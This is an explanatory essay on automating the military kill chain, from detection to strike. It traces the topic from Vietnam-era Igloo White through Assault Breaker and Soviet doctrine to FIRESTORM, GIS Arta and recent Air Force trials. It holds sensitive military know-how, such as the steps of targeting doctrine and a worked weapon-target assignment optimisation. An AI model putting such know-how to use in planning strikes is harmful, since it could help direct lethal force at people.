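# Automating the military kill chain from detection to strike

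## The steps of the kill chain and what it means to automate them

The kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds something, decides that it is a target, chooses a weapon, strikes and checks the result. The US military counts six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A failure at any step, such as a lost radio connection or a cloud over the target, stops everything after it. People used to do the work at each step and pass the result to the next by voice, paper or typed message. Software now does part of both jobs. The best-known examples are the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses, and the programs Israel's army used to draw up targets in Gaza. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, adds the example of the war in Iran, where AI automated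 or advised on parts of the chain before and after the weapon was fired.

"Automating the kill chain" can mean several quite different changes, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how people carry out the steps.

### One truck, six steps

In this imaginary example, a drone is flying over a river valley from which an enemy has been firing rockets. The example follows the procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's general manual on targeting.

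At 10:00 a sensor operator watching the drone's video notices a long truck under a tarpaulin beside a barn. The operator is searching this valley because intelligence staff identified it as a likely hiding place for launchers. This is the find step, and the truck is so far only an "emerging target", a detection that deserves a second look. The operator and the intelligence staff must now decide whether it needs immediate action, can wait for the normal planning process, or matches something already on a list. If they cannot tell, they keep looking. If it is not a target, they drop it or add it to the no-strike list, the register of protected places and things such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

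To fix the truck, analysts point more sensors at it and compare their readings. They want a positive identification, meaning a judgement from observed features that the object is what they think it is, and a location exact enough for a weapon to hit. They also estimate the "window of vulnerability", which is how long the truck will stay exposed. By 10:12 they have concluded that it is a rocket launcher and will probably move within the hour.

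The truck moves at 10:15. Tracking it means keeping a sensor on it from the fix until the effect of the strike is clear, which may require taking a drone off another task. If the truck drives into a wood and the operators lose sight of it, they will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again, because a truck that comes out on the far side may not be the same one.

The target step has the most tasks. It begins with target validation, which checks that a nominated target is lawful, correctly identified and still matches its description in the file. Operations staff check the truck against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when forces may fire. A military lawyer advises. Weapons specialists work out which munition would do the job and which unit could deliver it in time. Others estimate the harm to civilians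 and clear friendly aircraft from the area. Then the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses the strike. The Joint Chiefs concede that this step can take a long time, and they allow staff to start it during the earlier steps. In the example, approval comes at 10:40.

At 10:42 the order to engage goes to an aircrew, who must receive and understand it. Identification continues during the attack, because the truck may have stopped beside a bus by now. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, the attack must stop. The bomb lands at 10:48.

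Sensor operators and analysts then assess the result, first checking whether the weapon hit and roughly estimating the damage. The Joint Chiefs consider this first assessment generally insufficient to justify a second strike, except after a confirmed miss. A later, fuller assessment includes how well the munition worked and what else it damaged.

The steps overlap, and one armed aircraft with good sensors can carry out all six by itself. The steps also need different resources: finding, fixing, tracking and assessing need sensors and people to interpret their data, while targeting and engaging need staff labour, forces and decisions. Software that recognises objects in video therefore helps mostly with the first group, and planning and messaging software helps mostly with the second.

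Other forces divide the process differently. US land forces use decide, detect, deliver and assess. Special operations forces use find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate, because a raid yields documents and phones that lead to the next target. NATO (2016) adds an "exploit" step to the six American steps. These are all outlines, and the detailed US manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so public discussion relies on the general doctrine.

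### The longer cycle around the chain

The six steps belong to the fifth phase of a longer process, the joint targeting cycle. In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and states who may validate and approve targets. In the second, analysts develop and rank possible targets, and in the third, specialists match weapons to them and estimate the effects. In the fourth, the commander approves a list and staff assign forces to the targets on it. Units plan and carry out the missions in the fifth phase, and the results are assessed in the sixth. The phases can overlap and repeat.

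The depot that supplies the truck's rockets shows the cycle better than the truck does, because it stays put. Someone nominates the depot (formally proposes it for attack), and analysts open an electronic folder on it. When the folder meets a set standard, the depot joins a list of candidates. The intelligence agencies may then vet it, which means giving a second opinion on what the place is. The Joint Chiefs reserve this optional step for cases where the commander sees a high risk of error or of mixed civilian and military use, reasoning that vetting everything would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies' answer is unfavourable.

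Next, a board normally validates the targets. Valid targets go on the joint target list or, if some condition applies to them, the restricted target list. Each part of the force then nominates targets from these lists that it wants struck in a given period. Staff merge the nominations into one ranked list, with a "cut line" showing roughly where the aircraft and munitions will run out, and the commander approves it.

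If expected civilian harm exceeds the criteria set for the region, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president. The Joint Chiefs rule out making any such decision on casualty numbers alone. A military lawyer must also be immediately available and should be consulted at every level of command, but this doesn't require a lawyer to sign off on each strike.

Striking the depot is deliberate targeting, in which targets are known and planned in advance, usually days ahead. The model timeline for planned air strikes runs 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying. The truck calls for dynamic targeting, which is used for targets that are found, or change, too late for the planned cycle. It usually takes place within the current 24-hour period.

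Doctrine has a middle category, the "on-call" target, for which staff plan the attack in advance and wait for the target to appear. The 2026 air campaign against Iran blurred the line much further. Allies also differ over when identification happens. Italy attached a reservation to the NATO doctrine, holding that positive identification falls in the execution phase only for dynamic targeting. Nobody disputes that the truck is identified in that phase, so identification, validation and approval must all fit into the time before it drives away. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same diligence in both kinds of targeting, but accept that analysts may know a dynamic target in less detail when the weapon is released.

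### Three different things to automate

Software can perform just one step of the chain. For example, a program that recognises vehicles in video might flag the truck at 10:00, but an analyst still looks at the picture and a person still types the coordinates into the next system.

Automating the handovers between steps is a separate task that doesn't require sophisticated recognition software. Between 10:00 and 10:48 the truck's details changed hands about five times, from the sensor operator to the intelligence staff, to operations, to the weapons specialists, to the commander and to the aircrew. If each transfer takes two minutes of retyping and telephoning, connecting the systems saves ten of the 48 minutes. It also removes a chance to catch errors, because a person who retypes a coordinate may notice that it lies in the middle of a village. The Joint Chiefs raise a similar concern about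 weather data. When one machine passes the data straight to another, the recipient may not know whether a forecaster has reviewed them, and a commander may accept a risk based on an outdated reading.

Removing the human decision is different from automating the steps or the handovers. The approval at 10:40 disappears, and the software's output leads directly to the strike. This requires neither a network nor a long chain. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s, had no connected staff process behind it, but according to Just Security it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A force can also automate most of the steps and all of the handovers and still have an officer approve each strike. The hard question about human judgment in these systems is whether that officer has enough time and information to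 make a real decision.

In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote of their own software that "targeting automation is decision support technology." They added that many parts of the targeting process were automated but that no single tool covered all of it, and they warned staff against substituting automation for expertise.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The second definition follows the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). International law has no equivalent definition, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have not agreed on how to define lethal autonomous weapons.

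A semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two. It engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may track, prioritise and home in on them by itself. A munition that an officer sends after the truck on the valley road is semi-autonomous, but one sent to hit any rocket truck it finds in the valley is autonomous, because the Department of Defense does not accept a type of vehicle as a specific group.

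This distinction can blur when time passes between choosing a target and attacking it. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones launched at a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and whether the commander's original choice still covers the tanks it finds. The distinction also depends on policy. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack, which in practice makes them semi-autonomous.

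The Pentagon's directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. On the ordinary reading, it does not cover a program that puts the truck at the top of an officer's screen, however much the strike depends on that ranking. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects this division and proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The argument has force, since in the example nearly everything that determined the truck's fate happened before the bomb left the aircraft. Its weakness is that it is hard to say where the weapon system ends, because a shared map or a database of coordinates also affects who gets hit. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

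### Latency, throughput and the wish for speed

Claims that software has made targeting "faster" mix two measurements. Latency is the time one target takes to pass from detection to strike, which was 48 minutes for the truck. Throughput is the number of targets a system handles in a given time.

Suppose a cell has one analyst, who needs 30 minutes to identify a target, a validation team that needs 20 minutes to check it and estimate the harm, and a commander who needs 10 minutes to decide. Each target takes 60 minutes from start to finish, which is the cell's latency. Throughput is two targets an hour, because the analyst identifies only one every 30 minutes. A second analyst raises throughput to three an hour, the most the validation team can check, but latency stays at 60 minutes.

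If software replaced the analysts and identified a target in one minute, latency for a single target would fall to 31 minutes, but throughput would stay at three an hour. If the software put forward 60 targets an hour, about 57 would be waiting after the first hour, which is 19 hours of work for the validation team. To keep pace, the team would have to check each target in one minute instead of 20, and the commander would have to decide in one minute instead of ten.

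Planned air campaigns combine long latency with high throughput, and the latency does no harm when the target is fixed, like a bridge. Each day's strikes take about three days to prepare, but the staff usually work on at least five daily orders at once, from the one they are assessing to the one they have just begun, so a new set of strikes is ready every day.

The first reason armed forces want a faster kill chain is that some targets move. A launcher that fires and drives off can be hit for only a few minutes, and even a perfect identification is useless after that. The second reason is that they need to process more information with scarce resources. Demand for intelligence collection has generally exceeded supply, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge, and someone has to watch every hour of video. The third reason is that the enemy is also trying to strike first. While a staff discusses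 whether to attack a launcher, its crew may be preparing to fire, and enemy drones are looking for the staff's own launchers and headquarters. Each side gains by finishing first, so a force that shortens its chain puts pressure on its opponent to do the same.

Militaries can also save time without software. For the most urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs recommend deciding as much as possible in advance, including who may approve what, and giving authority to whichever headquarters has the best information. They also allow a commander to accept more risk to civilians and friendly troops in order to respond faster, for instance against weapons of mass destruction in a major war.

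## From Igloo White to the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex

Half a century before the Maven Smart System, the US Air Force ran a kill chain through a computer to attack North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through southern Laos that supplied the war in South Vietnam. Laos was neutral and closed to large American ground forces (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Igloo White*), so the Air Force had to stop the trucks from the air, mostly at night and under tree cover. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had concluded that bombing North Vietnam itself was failing. In September 1966, on the advice of a summer study by civilian scientists, he ordered an electronic barrier. Its air-supported part, which the Pentagon later named Igloo White, began operating on 1 December 1967.

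### From sensor to bomb on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

*Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), a secret Air Force study since declassified, describes the system link by link, starting with the sensors, which aircraft dropped along the roads in strings of three to six. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the ground and detected vibration. Acoustic sensors, adapted from a Navy listening buoy, caught in the treetops and picked up sound. In 1968, Phantom jets replaced slower aircraft for the drops. They flew straight and level at about 1,000 kilometres an hour, 150 to 600 metres above the ground, and took photographs that analysts used to locate each sensor to within 40 to 60 metres. When triggered, a seismic sensor transmitted little more than its identity code.

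Aircraft circling at roughly 5,000 metres picked up the signals and relayed them to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand. The relay lost 40 to 60 percent of the data at first and about 17 percent by early 1969. Several times in 1968, many of the sensors seemed to go quiet. Staff traced the silences to the Air Force's own jamming planes, which were supporting B-52 raids.

At Nakhon Phanom, an IBM computer sorted the signals. Every five minutes it printed a chart showing how often each sensor had gone off in each of the previous 40 minutes. Specialists listened to the sound recordings and could add a letter to the chart: T for truck, A for aircraft, V for voices. When analysts saw activity pass from one sensor in a string to the next, they interpreted it as a convoy and worked out its direction and speed.

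The link to the bombers, a procedure called Commando Bolt, dates from November 1969. Two officers, a fighter pilot and an intelligence specialist, sat at screens on a balcony of the control room. Once they judged a convoy to be real, a marker nicknamed the "worm" moved down a map of the road at the convoy's computed speed, and the screen showed when the convoy should reach each of several preselected aiming points. For example, if the trucks were due at point Echo at 36 minutes past the hour, the officers would call for a strike there at that time. The lead jet found Echo by radio navigation, so its crew did not have to see the trucks.

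The cluster bombs covered a strip about 900 metres long. A truck driving at 15 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres a minute, so if the driver stopped for two minutes after the last sensor, the bombs would probably land ahead of him. Controllers could send the jets a correction if the sensors showed a change of speed.

General William McBride, a former commander of the centre, visited during the dry season of 1970–71 and put the delay in locating and tracking traffic at "less than five minutes". *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history, records that McBride was impressed enough to want the sensors to direct more strikes. But Caine noted that trucks sometimes moved when no aircraft were available, and that at other times several aircraft circled with nothing to attack.

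People approved each of these strikes. The two officers could compare one sensor with another or have a colleague listen in, but when the road was dark and under cloud, nearly everything they knew about the target came from that one string of sensors.

### Twenty thousand trucks

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,926 trucks between October 1970 and April 1971. Analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos at any one time, and North Vietnam had imported fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. Damaged trucks could be repaired and claimed again, but that can hardly explain a total six times the estimated number of trucks in the area. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later acknowledged that claims had at times been double the enemy's entire truck inventory. New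 criteria cut the 1970–71 total by about 1,500, but the claims for four dry seasons still came to 46,000.

Gunships, which patrolled the trail with their own night sensors and cannon, received credit for 12,741 of that season's trucks. Crews tried to videotape their attacks to check the figure, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and interpreters could confirm at most half of the reported hits. A hit also did not always destroy the truck. Nalty quotes one colonel who was sure of every kill, because a truck counted only if it blew up or burned, and another officer who suspected that the airborne controllers were reporting what their commanders wanted to hear.

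The strikes on predicted positions were even harder to assess. Caine found that, up to mid-January 1970, nobody had observed the results of 64 percent of the fast jets' attacks. On the night of 11 January, crews reported four fires and one silenced anti-aircraft gun from 23 attacks. Later photographs indicated 19 destroyed trucks, but nothing linked them to those attacks. Major General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's operations chief in 1972, doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

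This uncertainty affected every estimate of what the campaign achieved. The Seventh Air Force first reported that only 11.7 percent of the cargo entering Laos in the 1970–71 dry season had survived the journey. Momyer later estimated that about a quarter reached the troops in South Vietnam. Thomas Thayer, who had run the Pentagon office that analysed the war, thought that more than two thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield, though his estimate covered the whole campaign.

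The sensors were better at detecting trucks than the bombers were at hitting them. Caine cites an Air Force comparison from November 1969 in which the analysts' truck counts came very close to those of airborne observers, though they tended to slightly overcount large convoys. Writing during the campaign, he judged the system accurate and effective. Nalty, who could draw on the whole campaign and some North Vietnamese testimony, concluded that it had only inconvenienced the enemy. Both can be right, since Caine's best evidence concerns detection and Nalty's verdict concerns supplies.

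The Air Force assumed that any truck moving on the trail at night was an enemy truck. When American planners considered using the same sensors to police a ceasefire in 1972, General Lucius Clay, the Air Force commander in the Pacific, objected that the sensors could not tell friendly, enemy and neutral traffic apart. They had always had this limitation, but it had mattered less while the Air Force treated every vehicle on the road as a target.

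The North Vietnamese learned to exploit the system's dependence on its sensors. According to Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, they could recognise a sensor drop by eye, because the jet came in less steeply than on a bombing run and its load seemed to take longer to fall. Soldiers who knew roughly where a sensor lay could then destroy it, drive around it, or deceive it, perhaps by playing a recording of truck noises. Engineers built bypasses so quickly that planners at Nakhon Phanom had to rearrange the sensors into bands across whole valleys. Drivers set out after the day patrols left and before the night patrols arrived. Crews also moved some cargo off the roads, floating it down rivers in drums or pumping fuel through pipelines.

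The barrier's surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion. Laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications added $450 million, and the system cost about $200 million a year to run. North Vietnam got its replacement trucks from its allies. In March 1972 it invaded the South, partly from bases along the trail. The computer at Nakhon Phanom shut down at the end of that year.

### Assault Breaker

The next American attempt targeted tanks in Central Europe. NATO planners expected a Soviet attack to come in waves, with fresh divisions driving through the gap the first wave opened. To stop those divisions on the road, NATO would have to hit many moving vehicles at once, far behind the front. *DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991) traces the response to a 1976 study in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the necessary technologies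 existed but nobody had tried to combine them. In 1978 the Pentagon assigned that work to DARPA, its research agency, in a program called Assault Breaker.

In the Assault Breaker design, an aircraft well back from the front would find moving columns by radar. A ground station would combine the radar picture with other information and choose a target, and a ballistic missile would launch towards it. The radar would track both the column and the missile and send the missile corrections in flight. Over a "basket" near the tanks, the missile would release submunitions, small guided weapons that each searched for a tank and attacked its thin top armour. Igloo White had sent bombs to a convoy's predicted position, whereas Assault Breaker was meant to keep watching the column while the weapon was in the air. The submunitions, rather than a person, would also make the final identification, each attacking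 whatever its sensor recognised as a tank.

The engineers tested the pieces separately and then together at White Sands, New Mexico. The final trials in late 1982 included several failures. In the last one, five submunitions of one type each scored a direct hit on a different tank, while a rival type hit nothing. The tanks were stationary, and a radar on the ground stood in for the airborne one. Van Atta and colleagues argue that the results still justified full development, and that the budget and schedule probably ruled out a more realistic test. The trial showed that the parts could work together, but it was much weaker evidence that the system could pick out tanks in a moving column that was trying to hide.

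Software caused the worst delays, about a year's worth, mostly in the radar and its ground stations. A companion project called BETA was meant to narrow several hundred thousand objects observed by Army and Air Force sensors, in near real time, to perhaps a few thousand that might be worth attacking. Maven would face the same problem decades later. BETA needed far more new software than its planners had expected and never took part in the Assault Breaker trials, though American forces in Europe later used a test version.

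DARPA spent about $155 million on Assault Breaker and the studies behind it, and about $50 million more on the radar. The Army and Air Force never adopted the whole chain. They kept the parts that suited them, which became the JSTARS radar aircraft and the Army's ATACMS missile. Disputes between the services and the price of the submunitions held back the tank-hunting warhead. *Assault Breaker*, an entry in DARPA's official timeline, credits the programme with laying the foundation for several weapons that succeeded in service. That is true of the components, but it is little evidence about the chain as a whole.

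### Ogarkov and the two complexes

Soviet officers paid close attention to the complete design. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, had been arguing since the late 1970s that a new revolution in military affairs was under way, so Assault Breaker cannot have given him the idea. It did give Soviet theorists a concrete example of what they expected to face.

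Ogarkov argued that both superpowers had so many nuclear weapons, and retaliation was so certain, that no political aim could justify using them. Meanwhile, accurate long-range conventional weapons could increasingly do jobs that had once required a nuclear warhead, such as destroying an airfield or stopping a tank division far from the front. In an interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in May 1984, he said that these weapons could raise the destructive potential of conventional forces at least tenfold and bring them close to weapons of mass destruction in effect. A force that found its targets quickly enough might therefore win a major war in its opening days without using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would have to reorganise its forces around the new weapons and produce the electronics they depended on. Ogarkov lost his post that September and made the argument more forcefully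 in his 1985 book.

The theory's weakness was that it equated conventional weapons with nuclear ones based on what they could destroy when they hit. A nuclear warhead can still be effective if it misses by hundreds of metres or arrives after a division has moved a short distance. A guided submunition has to arrive in the right place at the right time and recognise a tank, so the effectiveness of the new weapons was limited by the quality of reconnaissance.

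Soviet writers built that dependence into their terminology. They called sensors, a command post with automated data processing, and weapons one "complex", a standing organisation designed for a single purpose, and distinguished two kinds by depth. The reconnaissance-strike complex, modelled on Assault Breaker, works at operational depth, from tens to hundreds of kilometres behind the front. It uses missiles and aircraft against targets such as headquarters, airfields and reserve divisions, usually under a senior command. The reconnaissance-fire complex works at tactical depth, within a few tens of kilometres, where artillery and its observers support units already in contact with the enemy.

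The difference also affects flight time. An artillery shell lands in under two minutes, often while the observer is still looking at the target. A long-range missile may fly for several minutes or, if it is a cruise missile, for an hour or more. The target can leave during that time, and the sensor that found it may no longer be in position to observe the result.

### The idea in Washington and in Ukraine

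American analysts then took the idea back. In the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, Andrew Marshall and his staff read the Soviet literature closely, and after the 1991 Gulf War "revolution in military affairs" became a fashionable phrase in Washington. DARPA later commissioned a study of its own part in that revolution, *Transformation and Transition*, for which Van Atta, Cook and colleagues prepared detailed case studies of the agency's programmes. The Gulf War also gave reason for caution, because coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, but the Air Force's own survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. Many of the objects they hit were probably decoys or ordinary trucks.

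Assault Breaker nevertheless kept its appeal. In 2014, when the Pentagon was looking for a new technological advantage, War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* recalled that Assault Breaker was meant to "rip the heart" out of a Soviet attack and offered its rapid development as an example to follow. By 2019, DARPA was working on a successor aimed at Russia and China (Doubleday, 2019, *DARPA advancing 'Assault Breaker II' to test technologies underpinning multi-domain operations*).

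Russia's army inherited both Soviet concepts and has tested them in Ukraine, with very different degrees of success. At tactical depth, a small drone such as the Orlan-10 finds a target and an artillery battery fires on it. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported in November 2022 that Russian guns could hit a target within three to five minutes of a drone spotting it. Ukrainian forces work in much the same way, with their own drones and fire-direction software. The drone can stay overhead, correct the fire and film the result, which solves much of the assessment problem that the Air Force could not solve in Laos. This method works only while the drone survives and keeps its radio link.

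Russia did much worse at operational depth at first. In the opening days of the invasion, its missiles accurately struck positions that Ukrainian air-defence units had recently left, because the targeting information was old. By 2024, Russian drones were flying far enough behind the front to watch airfields and launchers while a ballistic missile was on its way, which brought Russia's reconnaissance-strike complex closer to what Soviet theorists had imagined.

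Drone crews can misidentify targets even with continuous video. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had deployed wooden decoys of HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drone crews mistook the decoys for real launchers and passed their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. An American diplomat told the paper that Russia had by then reported hitting more HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent, an overcount like the one in Laos.

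## Pairing weapons with targets, from AFATDS to FIRESTORM

The Russian crews who fired cruise missiles at wooden HIMARS launchers in 2022 relied on two judgements, that the objects were real launchers and that a launcher was worth a cruise missile. The second judgement is part of weapon-target pairing, the choice of which available weapon and unit should strike each target. Armies used computers for part of this step long before they had software that could recognise a truck, because much of it is arithmetic on lists of weapons, ranges and stocks.

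### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers study the step as the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target *i* has a value *V*, a number for how much the attacker wants to destroy it. Each weapon of type *j* has a probability *p* of destroying that target. A target survives only if every weapon sent against it fails, so its chance of survival is the product of the separate chances of failure. The planner looks for the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

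Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here *x* is the number of weapons of type *j* sent against target *i*. It must be a whole number, and the planner cannot use more weapons than are in stock. The sum is the total target value that the attacker expects to remain after the strikes.

Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 6. Weapon 1 has a 90 percent chance against A and 80 percent against B. Weapon 2 has a 70 percent chance against A but only 10 percent against B. If the attacker fires both weapons, there are four possible assignments.

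| Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 10 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.9 = 6.4 |
| B | A | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.2 |
| A | A | 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 6 = 6.3 |
| B | B | 10 + 6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 11.08 |

The best assignment sends weapon 1, the better weapon, against B, the less valuable target, because weapon 2 is nearly useless against B. A planner who took the largest gain at each step would send weapon 1 to A, then send weapon 2 to A as well because it gains slightly more there than against B, and end up with 6.3.

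Checking every assignment soon becomes impossible. Ten weapons can be assigned to ten targets in ten billion ways. For twenty of each, there are about 10²⁶ assignments, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than three billion years. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every large instance of such a problem quickly, and one that did could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems. The problem is easier when the number of targets is fixed. For that case, *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper mainly about dividing dangerous objects among handlers, gives a method that comes as close to the best answer as the user likes in reasonable time.

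Approximate methods also do well on problems of realistic size. Ahuja, Kumar, Jha and Orlin reported in 2007 that they could solve instances with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and get almost optimal answers for 200 of each within a few seconds. The computation should therefore pose little difficulty for a brigade with a few dozen guns.

The inputs are a bigger difficulty. Multiplying the chances of failure assumes that the weapons fail independently. If two infrared-guided bombs each have a 70 percent chance of destroying a target in clear weather, the target's calculated chance of survival is 9 percent, but a thick cloud could defeat both bombs. The situation also changes while the weapons are in use. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes later versions of the problem in which a weapon's chance of success falls with time, or in which the software recalculates the pairings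 after each round of firing.

### AFATDS and the commander's guidance

The US Army's main tool for pairing weapons with targets is the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which the Marine Corps also uses. It relies heavily on rules that officers write in advance. A high-payoff target list ranks the kinds of target whose loss would most help the commander's plan. Target selection standards set how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone may act on it. An attack guidance matrix lists when to attack each kind of target, with what weapon, and to what effect. Under this guidance, the staff might attack rocket launchers at once with rockets but leave supply trucks until guns are free.

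Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System*, follows one target through the first version of AFATDS. A JSTARS radar aircraft, the descendant of Assault Breaker's radar, detects an enemy surface-to-surface missile and sends the report to AFATDS at a corps headquarters. The software checks the high-payoff target list and pairs the target with a weapon. It finds that the flight path of the Army's own missile would cross an air corridor, so an amber warning appears on the operator's screen. The operator clicks "OK", and a message goes to the Army's liaison team at the air operations centre. An officer there clicks a handshake icon and approves or refuses. If the officer approves, the mission goes straight to the firing unit. The previous method used paper charts, floppy disks and long telephone calls.

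The operators in this scenario spend their time on airspace, and nobody at either desk rechecks whether the reported missile is a missile. Hughes added that the optimum system would need no operator intervention at corps headquarters, and that the designers of AFATDS had planned for it to work that way. The idea of taking a person out of this part of the chain is therefore at least 30 years old and did not depend on machine learning.

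In Hughes's scenario, AFATDS handles the target as it arrives instead of finding the best assignment for all targets together. In the example above, if A appeared first, the obvious choice would be weapon 1, and B would then get weapon 2, for a surviving value of 6.4. A commander who foresaw this could write a rule reserving weapon 1 for targets like B, which would lower the figure to 4.2. Written guidance is a rough substitute for the optimiser, but an officer can read the rule and see why the software chose a particular unit. It works badly when the battle no longer resembles the one the staff expected.

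### FIRESTORM at Project Convergence

FIRESTORM was the Army's attempt to pair weapons with targets using far more data and in far less time. It was the centre of Project Convergence 2020, which the Army held at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona that August and September as the first in a yearly series of exercises. Janes (2020), whose reporter attended, counted 34 technologies at the event. The scenario was a war in 2035.

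According to Fox News, FIRESTORM took in radio data links, video, terrain and navigation data, weather, target coordinates and enemy positions. It compared these with a database and recommended the "best shooter", the most suitable weapon for the target. It also updated the shared map of friendly and enemy forces. A U.S. Army account adds that it also tasked the weapons, which automated the handover to them as well as the choice.

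Army officials said that the time from sensor to shooter had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The figure became famous, but the accounts of it measure different things:

- General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said before the exercise that earlier experiments had taken less than 20 seconds from the moment a satellite or drone detected a target to the moment the artillery opened fire, as Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* reported.
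- C4ISRNET (2020) started the clock when a sensor collected the data and stopped it when a weapon received the order to engage. Officials told the outlet that the time depended on the quality of the network and on how many relays the data passed through.
- Janes described the goal as a shorter decision-making cycle.
- An U.S. Army article on FIRESTORM gives 32 seconds, against almost 20 minutes for earlier technology to get information back to the soldier.

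None of these intervals includes the flight of the shell or the assessment afterwards. They also do not separate the time saved by faster computing from the time saved by dropping a step. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War* reported that coordinates no longer had to go through lengthy procedures at higher headquarters before reaching a weapon. That change does not require AI, and it removes a review as well as a delay.

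People did more in the desert than one might infer from the 20-second figure. A human still approved each pairing, The National Interest reported, and Army engineers monitored the code as targeting data moved through it. Brigadier General Ross Coffman told The Washington Times (2020) that programmers changed the software on site during the event because the government had built FIRESTORM itself and needed no company's permission to alter it. Coffman led demonstrations for a room full of senior officers, according to Stars and Stripes.

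The Army staged those demonstrations to show specific "threads", or chosen routes from a sensor to a weapon, in a sequence of set scenarios. The exercise seemed to the Janes reporter to have met the 20-second goal, but a series of misfires then raised the question of whether the network was a single point of failure. The exercise is good evidence that the Army could connect these machines and pass a target between them in seconds. It is poor evidence about whether FIRESTORM chose better weapons than a fire-support officer would have, because the Army's headline result was a time, not a comparison of choices. It is even weaker evidence about how well the system could find targets among civilians and decoys, because the organisers of a staged demonstration decide what there is to find.

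### GIS Arta in Ukraine

Less than two years later, Ukraine's army was using software for the same step in combat. *The Times* of London reported in May 2022 on GIS Arta, which Ukrainian programmers had developed with the help of British digital-mapping companies. Drones, rangefinders, radars and soldiers with smartphones supply a target's position, and the software selects guns, mortars, missile units or armed drones within range. Journalists compared it to a ride-hailing app, which finds a nearby driver for each passenger. With the software, guns can stay scattered instead of standing together in a battery, and several can still fire at the same point from different directions, which makes it harder for Russian artillery to find them and shoot back.

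*The Times* reported that the software cut the time required from 20 minutes to one. It also linked the software to the battle on the Siverskyi Donets river that month, when Ukrainian fire destroyed dozens of Russian vehicles at a pontoon crossing. It is hard to say how much the software contributed. A Ukrainian military engineer said afterwards that he had scouted the bank and worked out in advance where the Russians would build their bridge, so the gunners knew where to look. A column of armoured vehicles waiting at a pontoon is also among the easiest targets to identify.

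GIS Arta is still better evidence than Project Convergence in one respect, because it was used while an enemy was trying to jam the links and destroy the guns. Its speed was less useful when Ukraine ran short of shells in the winter of 2023–24, and gunners had to leave alone many targets they could have hit in time.

### The DASH experiments

Neither FIRESTORM nor GIS Arta produced a published comparison between the software's choices and those of people working on the same problems. The US Air Force has tried to make one through the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series it began in Las Vegas in 2025. Software companies get about two weeks to build tools for one part of the work of air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Most of the published results come from the Air Force's own public affairs staff.

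The first DASH, in April 2025, dealt with the early step of deciding which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable. Four company teams and one Air Force team took part. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the teams with software decided seven times faster, and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions with an error rate similar to people's. These results probably overstate the software's benefit a little, because everyone had already practiced on one scenario before using it.

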